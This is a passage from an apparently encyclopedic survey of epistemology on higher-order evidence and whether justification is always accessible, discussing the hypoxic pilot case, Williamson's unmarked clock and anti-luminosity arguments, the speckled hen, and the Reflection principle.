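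You could reject the assumption that a conclusion is always at least as well supported as the facts that entail it. Smithies replies that rejecting it would blur the difference between deduction and induction. Christensen agrees with Smithies about the entailment. He also notes that, in the drug case, a friend who knows everything you know about the puzzle and your coffee has no reason to doubt the answer. He still counts the information about the drug as evidence, but an unusual kind whose bearing depends on who has it.

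Schoenfield explains why this is hard for Bayesians, who think that your confidence in a claim after learning something should match your earlier confidence in the claim on the supposition that you would learn it. In her example, a cargo pilot on the way to Philadelphia has to judge whether there is enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Before takeoff, the pilot should think that certain gauge readings would make this very probable. Supposing also that the pilot will be short of oxygen when reading the gauges makes no difference, because the pilot's mental state doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. By the Bayesian rule, the pilot should therefore stay confident after a warning about hypoxia. If the right response is to drop back to 0.5, then before the flight the pilot should expect that responding rationally to the warning will lead to less accurate beliefs than ignoring it.

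Bayesians have no such trouble with faulty instruments. Suppose you are 0.8 confident that a wall is red, and a color detector that is right with probability *r* reads "red." The probability that the wall is red becomes

0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)).

If r is 0.9, this is about 0.97. If you then learn that the detector does no better than chance, so that r is 0.5, you go back to 0.8.

Could the pilot treat reasoning as an instrument too? Schoenfield tries this out. The pilot begins 0.5 confident that the gauge readings support the conclusion that there is enough fuel, judges that they do, becomes confident, and returns to 0.5 on hearing about the hypoxia. Confidence about the fuel rises and falls with confidence about what the readings support. This sounds like just what a sensible person would do, but it is incoherent:

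1. The warning can only return the pilot to 0.5 if 0.5 was the right starting point on whether the readings support the conclusion.
2. Since confidence about the fuel follows confidence about support, the readings by themselves then make it only 0.5 probable that there is enough fuel.
3. So the readings by themselves don't support the conclusion.
4. A pilot who works this out should be almost certain that they don't, and has no reason to begin at 0.5 or to judge afterwards that they do.

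Schoenfield suggests distinguishing what you would say if you had five seconds to answer from what you would think after careful reflection. In forming quick opinions, the pilot treats the results of careful reflection as an expert's advice, and the warning is a reason to stop trusting that expert. On this view, the pilot is uncertain where careful reflection leads but need not be uncertain about what rationality requires. Julia Staffel's 2025 book *Unfinished Business* also distinguishes the attitudes we hold while still thinking a question through from those we settle on.

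Schoenfield offers only a sketch, and it describes how ordinary people back down, not what an ideal thinker would do. Still, it weakens the case against JJ. If people can reasonably give up a belief after such a warning without being uncertain what their evidence supports, the fact that they should give it up doesn't show that evidence ever supports such uncertainty.

The Bayesian problem would be much bigger if most evidence were like the warning. In 2022, Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order evidence. In a conference talk, Elmitt (2026) accepts this but distinguishes two kinds of higher-order evidence, and argues that separating them avoids a near-universal breakdown of the usual Bayesian rules.

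### Why should support be an exception?

If the pilot's evidence still supports his belief, a defender of JJ must deny that the evidence also supports doubting that it does. That can look like special pleading. Experts can mislead you about history or chemistry, so it is natural to think they could also mislead you about what your evidence supports.

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that a belief can be rational even when you have strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose you perfectly follow a correct rule of reasoning, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*," and then get misleading evidence that a drug has ruined your ability to follow it. The rule still requires you to believe the conclusion. If another correct rule requires you to give up any belief you have evidence that you formed badly, you ought both to keep the belief and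 to give it up.

You might try to remove the conflict by combining all the correct rules, with all their exceptions, into one master rule. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines that, as you look at a chart of what this rule requires in every possible situation, a trustworthy oracle tells you that the entry for your present situation is wrong. To avoid the conflict here, the master rule would have to be immune to such evidence or give no answer in such cases. She doubts that anyone could state the rule in a finite number of words, let alone use it for guidance.

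Another option is to accept that people in this position can't avoid breaking some rule. But most people who take the warning seriously think that giving up the belief is better than keeping it, and that needs explaining. One explanation is that some rules outrank others. But you could get evidence that the ranking is wrong, and you would need a further ranking to deal with that. This goes on forever unless some ranking is immune to doubt, and that ranking would have the same problems as the master rule.

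Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that evidence against your rationality doesn't always take away your justification for a belief. If she is right, negative infallibility (J¬Jp → ¬Jp) is false. As with akrasia in general, she criticizes the habit of ignoring such evidence but denies that the habit makes the belief irrational.

Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories of higher-order defeat escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument. Smithies doesn't need to escape it, because he too thinks that the warning leaves the evidence for the belief intact. To refute JJ, Lasonen-Aarnio also has to show that the warning supports doubt about what the evidence supports. She assumes that evidence that a flawed process produced a belief is also evidence that the belief was never justified. Smithies denies this, because you can reason badly and still arrive at a belief your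 evidence supports.

### Smithies's comparison with logic

Smithies's reply builds on something that most people who use probabilities already accept:

1. Every logical truth has probability 1 on any evidence, however hard it is to prove. If a famous logician tells you that a theorem is false, its evidential probability doesn't drop.
2. Truths about what evidence supports are like truths of logic in this respect.
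3. So no testimony, drug or pressure reading can make it less than certain that the pilot's evidence supports his conclusion.
4. It isn't certain that he reasoned well, because that is an ordinary fact about what happened in his head. The pressure reading is good evidence that he didn't.
5. The pressure reading therefore affects what a limited thinker can properly believe, and leaves what his evidence supports unchanged.

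For the claim about logic, Smithies borrows an argument from Christensen (2004). Kelly notices a grizzly cub nearby and knows that being near one is dangerous for anyone, but she doesn't put the two facts together. Cherry also knows about the danger but doesn't know that there is a cub near Kelly. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Someone with no failings like Kelly's would be certain of all logical truths, but wouldn't necessarily know empirical facts such as where the bears are.

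In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies explains the difference by saying that a logical truth itself justifies you in believing it. Experience can help you use this justification or stop you from using it, but it can't create or destroy it. On his view, a warning about hypoxia can therefore stop you from using your justification, but you still have it.

Evidence that someone reasoned badly is usually evidence that their conclusion lacks support. But if it is certain that the pilot's evidence supports his conclusion, then he has reason to believe that he reasoned badly and reached the right answer by luck. Smithies compares him to a mother who knows there is good evidence that her son is innocent, but suspects that her own belief comes from wishful thinking. She can sensibly think that she believes the right thing for the wrong reasons.

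The pilot is worse off than she is in one way, because he can see that the evidence is good only by using the reasoning he now has grounds to distrust, whereas she may be able to see this whatever her motives are. Smithies agrees that an actual pilot who told himself he had been lucky would only make himself more irrational. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Mattias Skipper objects that Smithies's view leads to irrational claims about one's own luck. Skipper also defends the argument that even an infallible reasoner would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that her beliefs about logic are irrational.

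Smithies uses doxastic justification to explain what is wrong with a pilot who refuses to back down. You base a belief properly on your evidence only if you are disposed to change it when your evidence no longer supports it. A pilot who ignores a warning about hypoxia would also ignore his co-pilot if he made an ordinary slip on another day and the co-pilot pointed it out. So even today, when his arithmetic is right, his belief isn't properly based on his evidence and he doesn't know that he has enough fuel.

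Smithies accepts that this stubborn pilot didn't know the answer even before the warning. A more cautious pilot did know it, and loses that knowledge by giving up the belief when warned. So two pilots can do the same arithmetic from the same readings, and only one of them knows the answer, because of how they would react to a warning that neither has seen yet. This also weakens one of Smithies's criticisms of Lasonen-Aarnio. In earlier work, she held that the stubborn pilot is unreasonable but keeps his knowledge. Smithies objected that this conflicts with our sense that the warning destroys his knowledge. But on Smithies's account the warning doesn't destroy it either, because the stubborn pilot didn't know the answer in the first place.

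### Are facts about support like facts of logic?

The comparison works well for the pilot because the relevant fact about support is arithmetical. But most evidence doesn't entail what it supports. Christensen imagines a juror who has seen overwhelming evidence against Jocko, including a video in which Jocko seems to boast about the murder. No rule of logic settles how strongly the video supports Jocko's guilt. The juror then learns that someone has slipped him a drug that distorts judgments about which explanation is best.

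There is still good reason to think that how strongly the juror's total evidence supports Jocko's guilt is an *a priori* matter. Any empirical information that bears on the strength of the case, such as whether Jocko has a twin, is either part of that evidence or something the juror doesn't know. Once we have fixed his total evidence, he has no further observations to consult on the question.

But *a priori* truths aren't all certain. Smithies notes that some may be impossible to establish conclusively, and the axioms, as he reads them, don't give those probability 1. Suppose a coin you know nothing about lands heads three times in a row. If you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.8. Statisticians also use another starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to heavily biased coins and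 yields (3 + 0.5) / (3 + 1), or 0.875. Both starting points satisfy the axioms of probability. With a threshold of 0.85, the second gives you justification to believe that the coin will land heads again, but the first doesn't.

If one of these numbers is the true degree of support, nobody has proved which one. Smithies could say that ideal reasoning would find a proof, but that is a strong claim, and the comparison with logic doesn't make it more credible. Or he could say that no exact number is correct, but then the accessibility constraint, which is about exact probabilities, doesn't apply to the case.

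Michael Titelbaum defends a similar view without relying on the comparison. He argues that because akrasia is irrational, a rational person can never be mistaken about what rationality requires in a given situation. But his argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the pilot is rationally akratic.

### Ideal pilots and ordinary ones

Smithies sees no reason why an ideally rational pilot couldn't stay confident after the warning. She would be perfectly sensitive to the evidence, so her confidence today wouldn't show any tendency to cling to mistakes on other days. But any human who stays confident today will have some tendency to stay confident when they are wrong.

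Christensen thinks even a perfect reasoner should become less confident in her conclusion when she gets strong but misleading evidence that she isn't perfect. She should respect this evidence as she would any other, even though she is in fact perfect. Smithies can reply that she does respect it, since she accepts that she is probably impaired and only denies that this bears on the arithmetic. But if she had passengers, she would be flying on because of her arithmetic while thinking she is probably in no state to do arithmetic. That seems reckless, even if some of our unease comes from picturing an ordinary human at the controls.

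Smithies has a separate standard of rationality for ordinary people, which takes account of human limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a related distinction from Schoenfield's earlier work. If you need to leave the house at 10:30 and always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to *make* is to leave at 10:00. Similarly, the ideal for the pilot may be to believe what his readings entail, while the best policy for someone who makes mistakes is to back down when he has evidence of making one.

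With two standards, we can say both that the pilot should keep his belief and that he should give it up. *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* (Bradley 2025) reaches a similar result by arguing that words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts. If this is right, a defender of JJ could accept that the pilot ought to give up his belief, in the sense of "ought" that matters in a cockpit, and say that JJ concerns another sense.

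This protects the principle but makes it less useful to the pilot, who wants to know what to do about a calculation that may be wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that an ideally rational agent doesn't need reasoning to extend her knowledge, because she already knows everything that follows from what she knows. She never has a calculation to worry about, so it is unclear what the pilot could learn from her.

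The distinction also raises a problem for Smithies's main argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that someone in the pilot's position should be akratic, because the ideal state is out of reach and an akratic state is the best one available. But his argument from Moore's paradox relies on our sense that akratic thoughts are absurd, which we get from imagining ordinary people thinking them. If akrasia is sometimes the best an ordinary person can do, Smithies needs another reason to think an ideal thinker's evidence could never support it.

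## Limited discrimination: the unmarked clock and the speckled hen

The pilot's case threatens the JJ principle only because he gets a misleading warning. Timothy Williamson's objection to principles of this kind relies only on the limits of ordinary eyesight. People can't tell very similar things apart, so he argues that they can't always tell how much they know, or even what it is rational for them to believe.

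In Williamson's simplest model, the lamp in the fog, you know a proposition if it is true in every situation you can't rule out. If the lamp is dim, you know that it isn't bright. But for all you know it is medium, and if it were medium, it might be bright for all you know. So the probability that you know it isn't bright is only 1/2. You know something without knowing that you know it, and the KK principle fails. Williamson proves that a model of this type contains a counterexample to KK if and only if it contains three situations related as dim, medium and bright are here.

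### The unmarked clock

A formal model proves little unless real situations fit it. Older attacks on KK used cases like that of a nervous student who thinks he is guessing in a history exam but answers correctly because of lessons he has forgotten. A defender of KK can deny that this student knows the answers. Williamson designed the unmarked clock example to be harder to dismiss.

You are looking across a room at a round clock face with one hand and no marks. The hand can point to any of 60 evenly spaced positions. You can rule out only the positions more than h steps from the real one. If h is 2 and the hand is at 20, the most you know is that it is somewhere from 18 to 22. In general, the most you know is that the hand is in a range of 2h + 1 positions.

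If the hand were at 21, you couldn't rule out 23, so you wouldn't know that it was somewhere from 18 to 22. The same goes for every position except 20. Williamson counts everything you know as your evidence, which leaves five equally probable positions. You know that the hand is in this range only if it is at 20, so the probability that you know this is 1/5.

If the same dial is divided into 1,500 positions and your eyesight stays the same, h becomes 50, the range contains 101 positions, and the probability that you know the hand is in it is 1/101. You know the hand is in the range, even though it is almost certain on your own evidence that you don't. Williamson calls this improbable knowing. You can even know that the probability is this low, because it is no higher than 1/101 wherever the hand points.

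Demanding more for knowledge makes the problem worse, since a larger h means a smaller fraction. Supposing that you are unsure how sharp your eyesight is doesn't help much either. Let m be the probability that your margin for error has exactly its real width, and suppose it is otherwise equally likely to be wider or narrower. If it is wider, you don't know that the hand is in the range. If it has its real width, the chance that you know is below 1/2, as before. So even if you always know when it is narrower, the overall probability that you know is less than (1 − m)/2 + m/2, which is 1/2.

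Williamson thinks improbable knowing also explains a puzzle about long deductions. A historian has carefully checked 500 claims and knows each of them. If deduction from what you know gives you further knowledge, she can come to know that all 500 are true, which sounds far too optimistic. Suppose the probability that she knows each claim is 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that she knows all 500 is then 0.99^500, which is less than 0.01. According to Williamson, we are tempted to deny that she knows the conjunction because this probability is so low, although she may well know it.

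### From knowledge to justified belief

So far this is a problem for KK, and JJ can hold where KK fails. Williamson extends the argument by modelling rational belief in the same way as knowledge. In each situation, some range of positions is compatible with everything it is rational for you to believe. Rational beliefs can be false, so this range needn't include the hand's real position. But if it is clear to you that the light is good and your eyes are working normally, so that limited discrimination is your only problem, Williamson argues that the range will be centred on the real position and equally wide wherever the hand points. It is then rational to believe that the hand is in a particular range of that width only if the hand is exactly in the middle of it. So it can be rational to believe something when it is almost certain on your evidence that believing it isn't rational.

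The threshold view gives a similar result without this model of rational belief. If the threshold is 0.9, h is 50, and the hand's real position is numbered 0, your evidence leaves open the 101 positions from −50 to 50.

1. It is certain that the hand is in this range, so you have justification to believe that it is.
2. If the hand were at 10, your evidence would leave open the positions from −40 to 60. Of these, 91 are in the original range, which would therefore have a probability of 91/101, or 0.901. You would still have justification.
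3. If the hand were at 11, the probability would be 90/101, or 0.891, and you wouldn't.
4. So you have justification to believe that the hand is in the range only if it is somewhere from −10 to 10. That is 21 of the 101 open positions.
5. The probability that you have this justification is 21/101, or about 0.21. You have justification to believe that the hand is in the range, but none to believe that you have it.

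You don't have justification to believe that you lack it either, since the probability that you lack it is only 0.79. The reasonable attitude is to withhold judgment. Dividing the dial more finely makes almost no difference, because the probability that you have it settles at 0.2.

Less natural propositions give worse results. Williamson describes one like the proposition in the middle row of this table, and reversing the construction gives the one in the last row.

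| Where the proposition says the hand is | Its probability | Open positions in which you would have justification to believe it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −50 to 50 | 1 | 21 of 101 | You have justification, but none to believe that you do |
| From −50 to 50, but not from 1 to 10 | 0.901 | 1 of 101 | You have justification, and also justification to believe that you don't |
| Anywhere except from −50 to −45 or from 46 to 50 | 0.891 | 100 of 101 | You lack justification, but have justification to believe that you have it |

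Together, the three rows refute all four conditionals of the accessibility thesis, but the failures occur only near the limits of what your evidence supports. If you claim only that the hand is within 85 steps of its real position, you have justification for the claim and justification to believe that you have it.

The arithmetic is correct, so a defender of JJ has to show that the clock model misdescribes your evidence. In a model with a single prior, the accessibility constraint holds if you have the same evidence in every situation your evidence leaves open. The clock model doesn't meet this condition, because your evidence is different for every position of the hand.

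### Is it only measurement error?

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* treats a glance at the clock as a measurement that can be slightly off. Suppose your glances are never wrong by more than two positions, the hand is at 23, and you read it as 21. You then know that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 23, a range centred on your reading. Williamson instead centres the range on the hand's actual position, as if every glance were perfectly accurate and you didn't realize it.

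The paper illustrates the difference with an example adapted from David Christensen. Chloe glances at the clock, and the hand looks to be at 21. But she knows that someone set it by rolling a 95-sided die, with 9 sides for position 20, 8 for 21, 18 for 22, 24 for 23 and 36 for 24. Given how often her glances are off by one, two or three positions, the probability of 22 is 0.3 and the probability of 21 is only 0.2. So she should bet on 22, which would make no sense if, as Christensen supposed, she could be in her present evidential situation only when the hand is at 21.

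If this is right, a given reading leaves the same positions open wherever the hand really is. You then have the same evidence in every situation left open, so the clock case does not count against JJ.

The objection works well for a digital thermometer, which displays a number. But a glance at the unmarked clock doesn't give you a number, and you may be unable to say exactly where the hand seems to point. You could then be unsure what your reading is, just as you are unsure where the hand is. The paper calls it a truism that everyone who shares an ideally rational person's evidential situation is also ideally rational. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that you can always tell which evidential situation you are in.

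### Evidence as the way the hand looks

Feldman and Conee's criticism of an early version of Williamson's argument assumes that positions you can't tell apart look the same to you. Williamson answers that they may look different in ways you can't detect. His example in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* supports this. A long line of people stand some distance away, arranged from tallest to shortest. You can't see any difference in height between neighbours, but the first person plainly looks taller than the last. If people whose heights you can't tell apart always looked equally tall, the first would look as tall as the second, the second as tall as the third, and so on, so the first and last would look equally tall, which they don't.

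A defender of JJ can accept this and still hold that your justification depends on how the hand looks. Williamson has a version of the clock case for this view, in which you always know exactly where the hand seems to point. If the hand is really there, you know that it is within h steps of that position, but if it is d steps away, you know only that it is within h + d steps.

Suppose h is 2 and the hand seems to be at 20. If it is at 20, you know that it is somewhere from 18 to 22. If it is at 21, the most you know is that it is somewhere from 17 to 23. So you know that it is from 18 to 22 only if it is at 20, and the probability that you know this is again 1/5. KK still fails, and improbable knowing still occurs, even if you are certain how things look, because what you know depends on how well the appearance matches reality, and you can't tell that from the appearance alone.

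JJ does better in this version. Wherever the hand actually is, you *believe* in the model that it is within two steps of where it seems to be. Suppose this is also what you have justification to believe. Your justification then depends only on how the hand looks, which is the same in every open situation, so you have justification to believe the same things in all of them. Both halves of the accessibility thesis therefore hold, although KK fails. If your evidence is just how the hand looks, the accessibility constraint holds too.

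It matters here that the evidence *is* the appearance, because JJ fails again if the appearances are still fully known but everything you know counts as evidence. Suppose h is 50 and the hand is where it seems to be. If it were d steps away, your evidence would leave open 101 + 2d positions, and the original range of 101 would have a probability of at least 0.9 only if d was 5 or less. That is true of 11 of the 101 open positions, so the probability that you have justification to believe the hand is in the range is about 0.11.

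Williamson thinks it is a mistake to restrict evidence to appearances. If you knew only what an appearance guarantees, you would know nothing about the hand, because any real position is compatible with its seeming to be at 20. But this is only a reason to think that *knowledge* depends on more than appearances. On the threshold view, the look of the hand can justify believing that it is near 20 by making this 0.95 probable, without ruling out any position.

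Williamson also denies that a belief based on a misleading appearance is fully justified. If the hand looks to be at 20 but is really at 30, he thinks you have an excuse for believing that it is near 20, not a justification. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, object that such excuses presuppose a further kind of justification. In their example, one surgeon kills a patient because someone switched the labels on two bottles, and another kills a patient by carelessly grabbing the nearest bottle. Both think they are doing the right thing, but only the first has an excuse, because only the first surgeon's belief is rational. So false beliefs can have a kind of rational justification that is more than blamelessness. This seems right, and JJ is about this kind of justification.

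### Are the margins realistic?

Some critics doubt the clock model even as an account of knowledge. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, point out that people often know quite specific things about their own ignorance. If the hand is at 20 and you can place it only to within five steps, you surely know that you can rule out neither 20 nor 19. But in Williamson's original model, the hand's actual position is the only one you know you can't rule out. You don't know that you can't rule out 19, because for all you know the hand is at 25, and if it were, you could rule out everything below 20.

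Dutant and Rosenkranz fix this by letting the range grow as the hand moves away from a central position. If the hand is at 20, you know it is between 15 and 25. If it is at 25, you know only that it is between 10 and 30. Both ranges include 19, as do those for the positions in between, so you know that you can't rule out 19. KK still fails, because when the hand is at 20, you know it is between 15 and 25, but for all you know it is at 25, and if it were, you wouldn't know this. One of their models has the same structure as Williamson's version with known appearances, although they reach it without mentioning appearances. The model applies just as well to someone estimating the total price of a full shopping cart.

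In their simpler models, you can fail to know something without knowing that you don't know it, but you always know whether you know that you don't know it. On Rosenkranz's view, you have justification to believe p when you are in no position to know that you are in no position to know p. If we add this view to the models, you always know whether you have justification, so JJ holds even though KK doesn't.

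But these models assume that you know exactly how the range would widen. Dutant and Rosenkranz also consider what happens if you don't. Suppose the hand is at 30 and your margin is 5, but for all you know it is 4. If it were 4, for all you knew it would be 3. With a margin of 3, you could rule out 26. So you know that you can't rule out 26, but you don't know that you know it. This way of deriving JJ therefore works only for people who know exactly how large their margin is.

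Cohen and Comesaña go further and offer models in which KK holds. Their models still allow for justified true beliefs that aren't knowledge, like Ashley's belief based on her stopped watch. They report in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* that the models don't allow for a related kind of case, in which someone sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Many philosophers think this person has a justified true belief that it is a barn but doesn't know it. Williamson's version with appearances does allow for such cases, which is a point in its favour.

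Williamson accepts that the original clock model is drastically simplified, since the observer in effect knows the exact limits of their eyesight. He therefore tries to derive the failure of KK from more general assumptions, chiefly that the model as a whole looks the same however you rotate it. These assumptions allow for observers who don't know how sharp their eyes are, or who see better near 12 and 6 o'clock. But he leaves probabilities out of the general argument because they are hard to generalize in the same way. Its conclusion is only that KK fails, which defenders of JJ can accept.

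### The anti-luminosity argument

The best reply to the clock example is that justification depends on appearances, and appearances are always evident. Williamson grants that appearances are always evident only for the sake of argument. He writes that "the inner world is not much easier to know than the outer" and that he finds his "phenomenal clock" at least as hard to read as a real one. If you can be unsure exactly how the hand looks to you, you can also be unsure what its appearance justifies you in believing, and the problem for rational belief returns.

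He has a general argument for this pessimism. Call a condition luminous if you are in a position to know that it obtains whenever it does. Feeling cold looks like a good candidate. Suppose you feel cold at dawn and warm up so slowly that you can't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. By noon you feel hot. All morning you pay close attention to whether you feel cold. Phillips (2024), in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

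1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Since you are paying attention, you know that you feel cold whenever you do.
2. If you know at one moment that you feel cold, you still feel cold a millisecond later.
3. You feel cold at dawn, so by step 1 you know that you do.
4. By step 2, you still feel cold a millisecond later. By step 1, you know this too, so you feel cold a millisecond after that, and so on until noon.
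5. But at noon you feel hot. So feeling cold isn't luminous.

Most critics attack step 2. Williamson supports it with the idea that knowledge must be safe from error. If you stopped feeling cold a millisecond from now, you would probably still believe you felt cold, and a belief that close to being false isn't knowledge. But Phillips explains that safety requires only that you don't hold the belief in nearby cases where it is false. If your belief ended exactly when the feeling did, it would be safe right up to the end.

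In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) argues that Williamson must assume that your feelings and your beliefs about them can fail to match even under ideal reflection, and that no defender of luminosity would grant this. One way to connect them is to say that the feeling is part of the belief, so you can't have the belief without the feeling.

Amia Srinivasan defends step 2 in *Are we luminous?*, and in *The Fragile Estate* (2013) she describes the dispute as largely empirical. According to Phillips, she thinks that misplaced confidence can prevent you from knowing even if it falls short of belief. Your belief that you feel cold might end when the feeling does, but it would be surprising if all your confidence vanished in the same millisecond, because physical systems rarely change so abruptly. Phillips replies that states of mind might change abruptly even if the brain doesn't.

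Phillips's own objection concerns the kind of belief that has a feeling as one of its parts. Such a belief exists only while the feeling lasts, and Phillips argues that someone who had it wouldn't grasp what followed from it or what it ruled out. Smithies explains accessibility on the Brains Blog by saying that you start from the introspective premise that you are in a certain conscious state and *deduce* that you have justification to believe something. If Phillips is right, you couldn't make that deduction from a belief of this kind.

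Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, suggests accepting Williamson's conclusion while holding that our beliefs about our own minds are mostly or always right. This may be enough for a special kind of self-knowledge, but it isn't enough for JJ, because even if you never formed a false belief about your justification, it might change without your evidence indicating that it had.

In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies shows that a defender of JJ must do more than point out that the principle is about justification and not knowledge. Near the end of the morning, you might have justification to believe that you feel cold even if the belief is too risky to be knowledge. But Smithies needs conditions that are evident in both directions. If you feel cold, you have justification to believe that you do, and if you don't, you have justification to believe that you don't. Since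 you can't have justification for both beliefs at once, you can never have justification to believe falsely that you feel cold. Smithies then uses another puzzle about discrimination to argue that a version of step 2 applies to justified beliefs about such conditions.

### The speckled hen

When you glance at a hen with three speckles, you can justifiably believe that you are having an experience of three speckles, but when the hen has 48, you can't justifiably believe that you are having an experience of 48 without counting. This difference is hard to explain if experiences are always evident. Ernest Sosa uses the puzzle to argue against the idea that merely having an experience justifies you in believing that you have it.

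Smithies first considers the answer that your experience of the second hen doesn't represent any exact number of speckles. He thinks this is correct but incomplete, because experience is sometimes more precise than judgment. For example, you may be able to tell two very similar shades, red-47 and red-48, apart when you see them side by side but do no better than chance when you see them one after the other. Your experience can then represent red-48 even though you can't reliably judge which of the two shades you are seeing.

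Sosa's own explanation is that your belief that you are experiencing red is safe from error, while your belief that you are experiencing red-48 isn't. Smithies objects that the same contrast arises for beliefs about the world, where safety can't explain it. If you hallucinate a bloody dagger, you can justifiably believe that something red is in front of you, but not that something red-48 is, even though both beliefs are false and therefore unsafe.

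He attributes the difference to how you base your beliefs on your evidence. You wouldn't believe that you were seeing something red unless your experience represented red. But you might easily believe that you were seeing red-48 when your experience represented red-47 or red-49. So even if you happen to be right, your belief isn't properly based on your experience. On this account, you *have* justification to believe that your experience represents red-48, but you can't use it to form a justified belief.

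Williamson's example of the cold morning becomes relevant again when beliefs must be properly based. If the evidence that justifies your belief that you feel cold is the feeling itself, a properly based belief must track the feeling closely. People with limited powers of discrimination can't do this near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. Smithies therefore concedes that Williamson's argument may show that, for any condition, there are cases where it holds but we can't form a justified belief that it does. But he denies that the argument shows anything about what we have justification to believe.

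Smithies thinks the argument depends on an ambiguity in what it means for two moments to be close. They can be close in the sense that you respond to them in almost the same way, or in the sense that your evidence supports almost the same things to almost the same degree. Neighbouring milliseconds in the morning are always close in the first sense. But if there is a sharp boundary, as Williamson assumes, then there is a last moment at which you feel cold, and Smithies says that your evidence changes radically at the next one. So if step 2 is about what your evidence puts you in a position to know, it is false at that point.

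### Justification you can't use

This reply is consistent, and the same distinction between having justification and using it protects JJ from the objections about infants and animals. But on the accessibility constraint, the probability that you have justification to believe something drops from 1 to 0 even if your evidence for it has only slipped from just above the threshold to just below it. If feelings are equally evident, the probability that you feel cold drops in the same way. Nobody could notice such a change. Smithies can reply that every boundary is like this, since "you feel cold" also goes from true to false in a single step. That is fair, but we don't usually think that evidence about a borderline case must be as clear-cut as the truth.

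The reply also treats introspection differently from eyesight. If you know that you often mistake position 19 for position 20, you should be less sure that the hand is at 20, and everyone agrees that this knowledge affects what your evidence supports. If you know that you often mistake red-47 for red-48, it seems just as reasonable to be less sure which shade you are experiencing. According to Smithies, though, this knowledge affects only which beliefs you can properly form, and your evidence for red-48 is as strong as before. His reason must be that you are aware of the hand only through your eyes but are aware of your own experience directly. Williamson would answer that you can fail to recognize even an experience you are directly aware of. The examples don't settle this. Someone who hesitates between the two shades seems to be responding sensibly to a real limit, but Smithies can say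 that an ideal thinker wouldn't have that limit.

Smithies recognizes that his reply might also prove too much. Suppose you see a real dagger, and your twin has a perfect hallucination of one. Smithies thinks you and your twin have the same evidence, because neither of you can always tell which case you are in. But an opponent could borrow his distinction and say that the twin has justification to believe that she is hallucinating but lacks the ability to use it. Facts about whether you are really seeing something would then be as accessible as facts about how things look, and accessibility would no longer be a reason to limit evidence to appearances.

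He answers that seeing a dagger requires the dagger to cause your experience in the right way, and that a demon could interfere with the causes without leaving any trace. The victim would then have no justification to believe that anything had gone wrong. Most people would agree, but they would also say that you have no justification to believe you are seeing red-48 when you can't tell it from red-47. Smithies accepts ordinary judgment about the demon's victim but rejects it about the shade. To justify treating the cases differently, he needs a way to tell whether a difference is missing from your evidence or is there but you can't detect it. Your inability to detect the difference can't be the test, because you can't detect it in either case.

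## Weaker constraints on higher-order probabilities

If the accessibility constraint is false, you can reasonably be unsure how probable your evidence makes rain. But the levels must still be connected in some way, because learning that your evidence strongly supports rain would surely give you a reason to expect rain. Several philosophers have looked for a principle that explains this without requiring certainty about evidential probabilities.

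Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues from disagreement that we need such a principle. Suppose you and Judy are judges who have heard the same case and know the same law. You think the defendant is probably liable, and then you learn that Judy is less confident. Presumably you should become at least slightly less confident too, but the accessibility constraint seems to imply otherwise:

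1. You know that you and Judy have the same evidence, so you know that it supports liability equally strongly for both of you.
2. Judy has no route to the truth except that evidence. Once you know how strongly it supports liability, her opinion gives you no further information about the defendant.
3. By the constraint, it is already certain how strongly your evidence supports liability.
4. So Judy's opinion makes no difference to how probable it is that the defendant is liable.

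Smithies can accept this conclusion as a claim about ideal judges and say that ordinary judges should become less confident, like the pilot with the hypoxia warning. Dorst answers that it is also hard to work out how much to allow for your own failings, so you should sometimes be unsure about that too. This is a good reason to doubt that the everyday standard is always accessible, but Smithies claims only that the ideal standard is.

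### Reflection

The most obvious link between the levels is the Reflection principle:

Pr(p given that Pr(p) = t) = t.

For example, given that your evidence makes rain exactly 0.7 probable, rain is 0.7 probable.

The accessibility constraint guarantees this. If Pr(p) is t, the constraint makes it certain that Pr(p) is t. Conditioning on a certainty changes nothing, so the probability of p given that Pr(p) is t is still t. For any other number s, the claim that Pr(p) is s has probability 0. The formula for conditional probability then gives no value, so Reflection imposes no constraint.

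Williamson proves that Reflection restores the full constraint in models with a single prior. The proof assumes that your evidence never rules out the situation you are in, that every situation has a prior above 0, and that Reflection holds in every situation. As before, E is the set of situations your evidence leaves open, x is a member of E, and F is the set your evidence would leave open in x.

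1. Take any situation y in F. In x, y has some probability b above 0. Since x is open, your evidence leaves open that y's probability is b. By Reflection, given that it is b, y is b probable. So your evidence doesn't rule out y, and everything in F is also in E.
2. By the same reasoning, if you were in any member of F, your evidence would leave nothing open outside F. So F has probability 1 throughout F.
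3. On your actual evidence, F has some probability a, which is above 0 because x is in F. Suppose a is less than 1. By step 2, F has probability a only in situations outside F. Given that F's probability is a, the probability of F would then be 0. But Reflection requires it to be a, so a must be 1.
4. E therefore contains nothing outside F, and you would have the same evidence in x as you have now.

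Dorst's *Evidence* covers models without a single prior. If Reflection holds throughout such a model, your evidence always makes it certain that there is no uncertainty about evidential probabilities. Such uncertainty can then arise only when your evidence leaves open what it supports but makes it certain, falsely, that it does not leave this open.

### From Reflection to Trust

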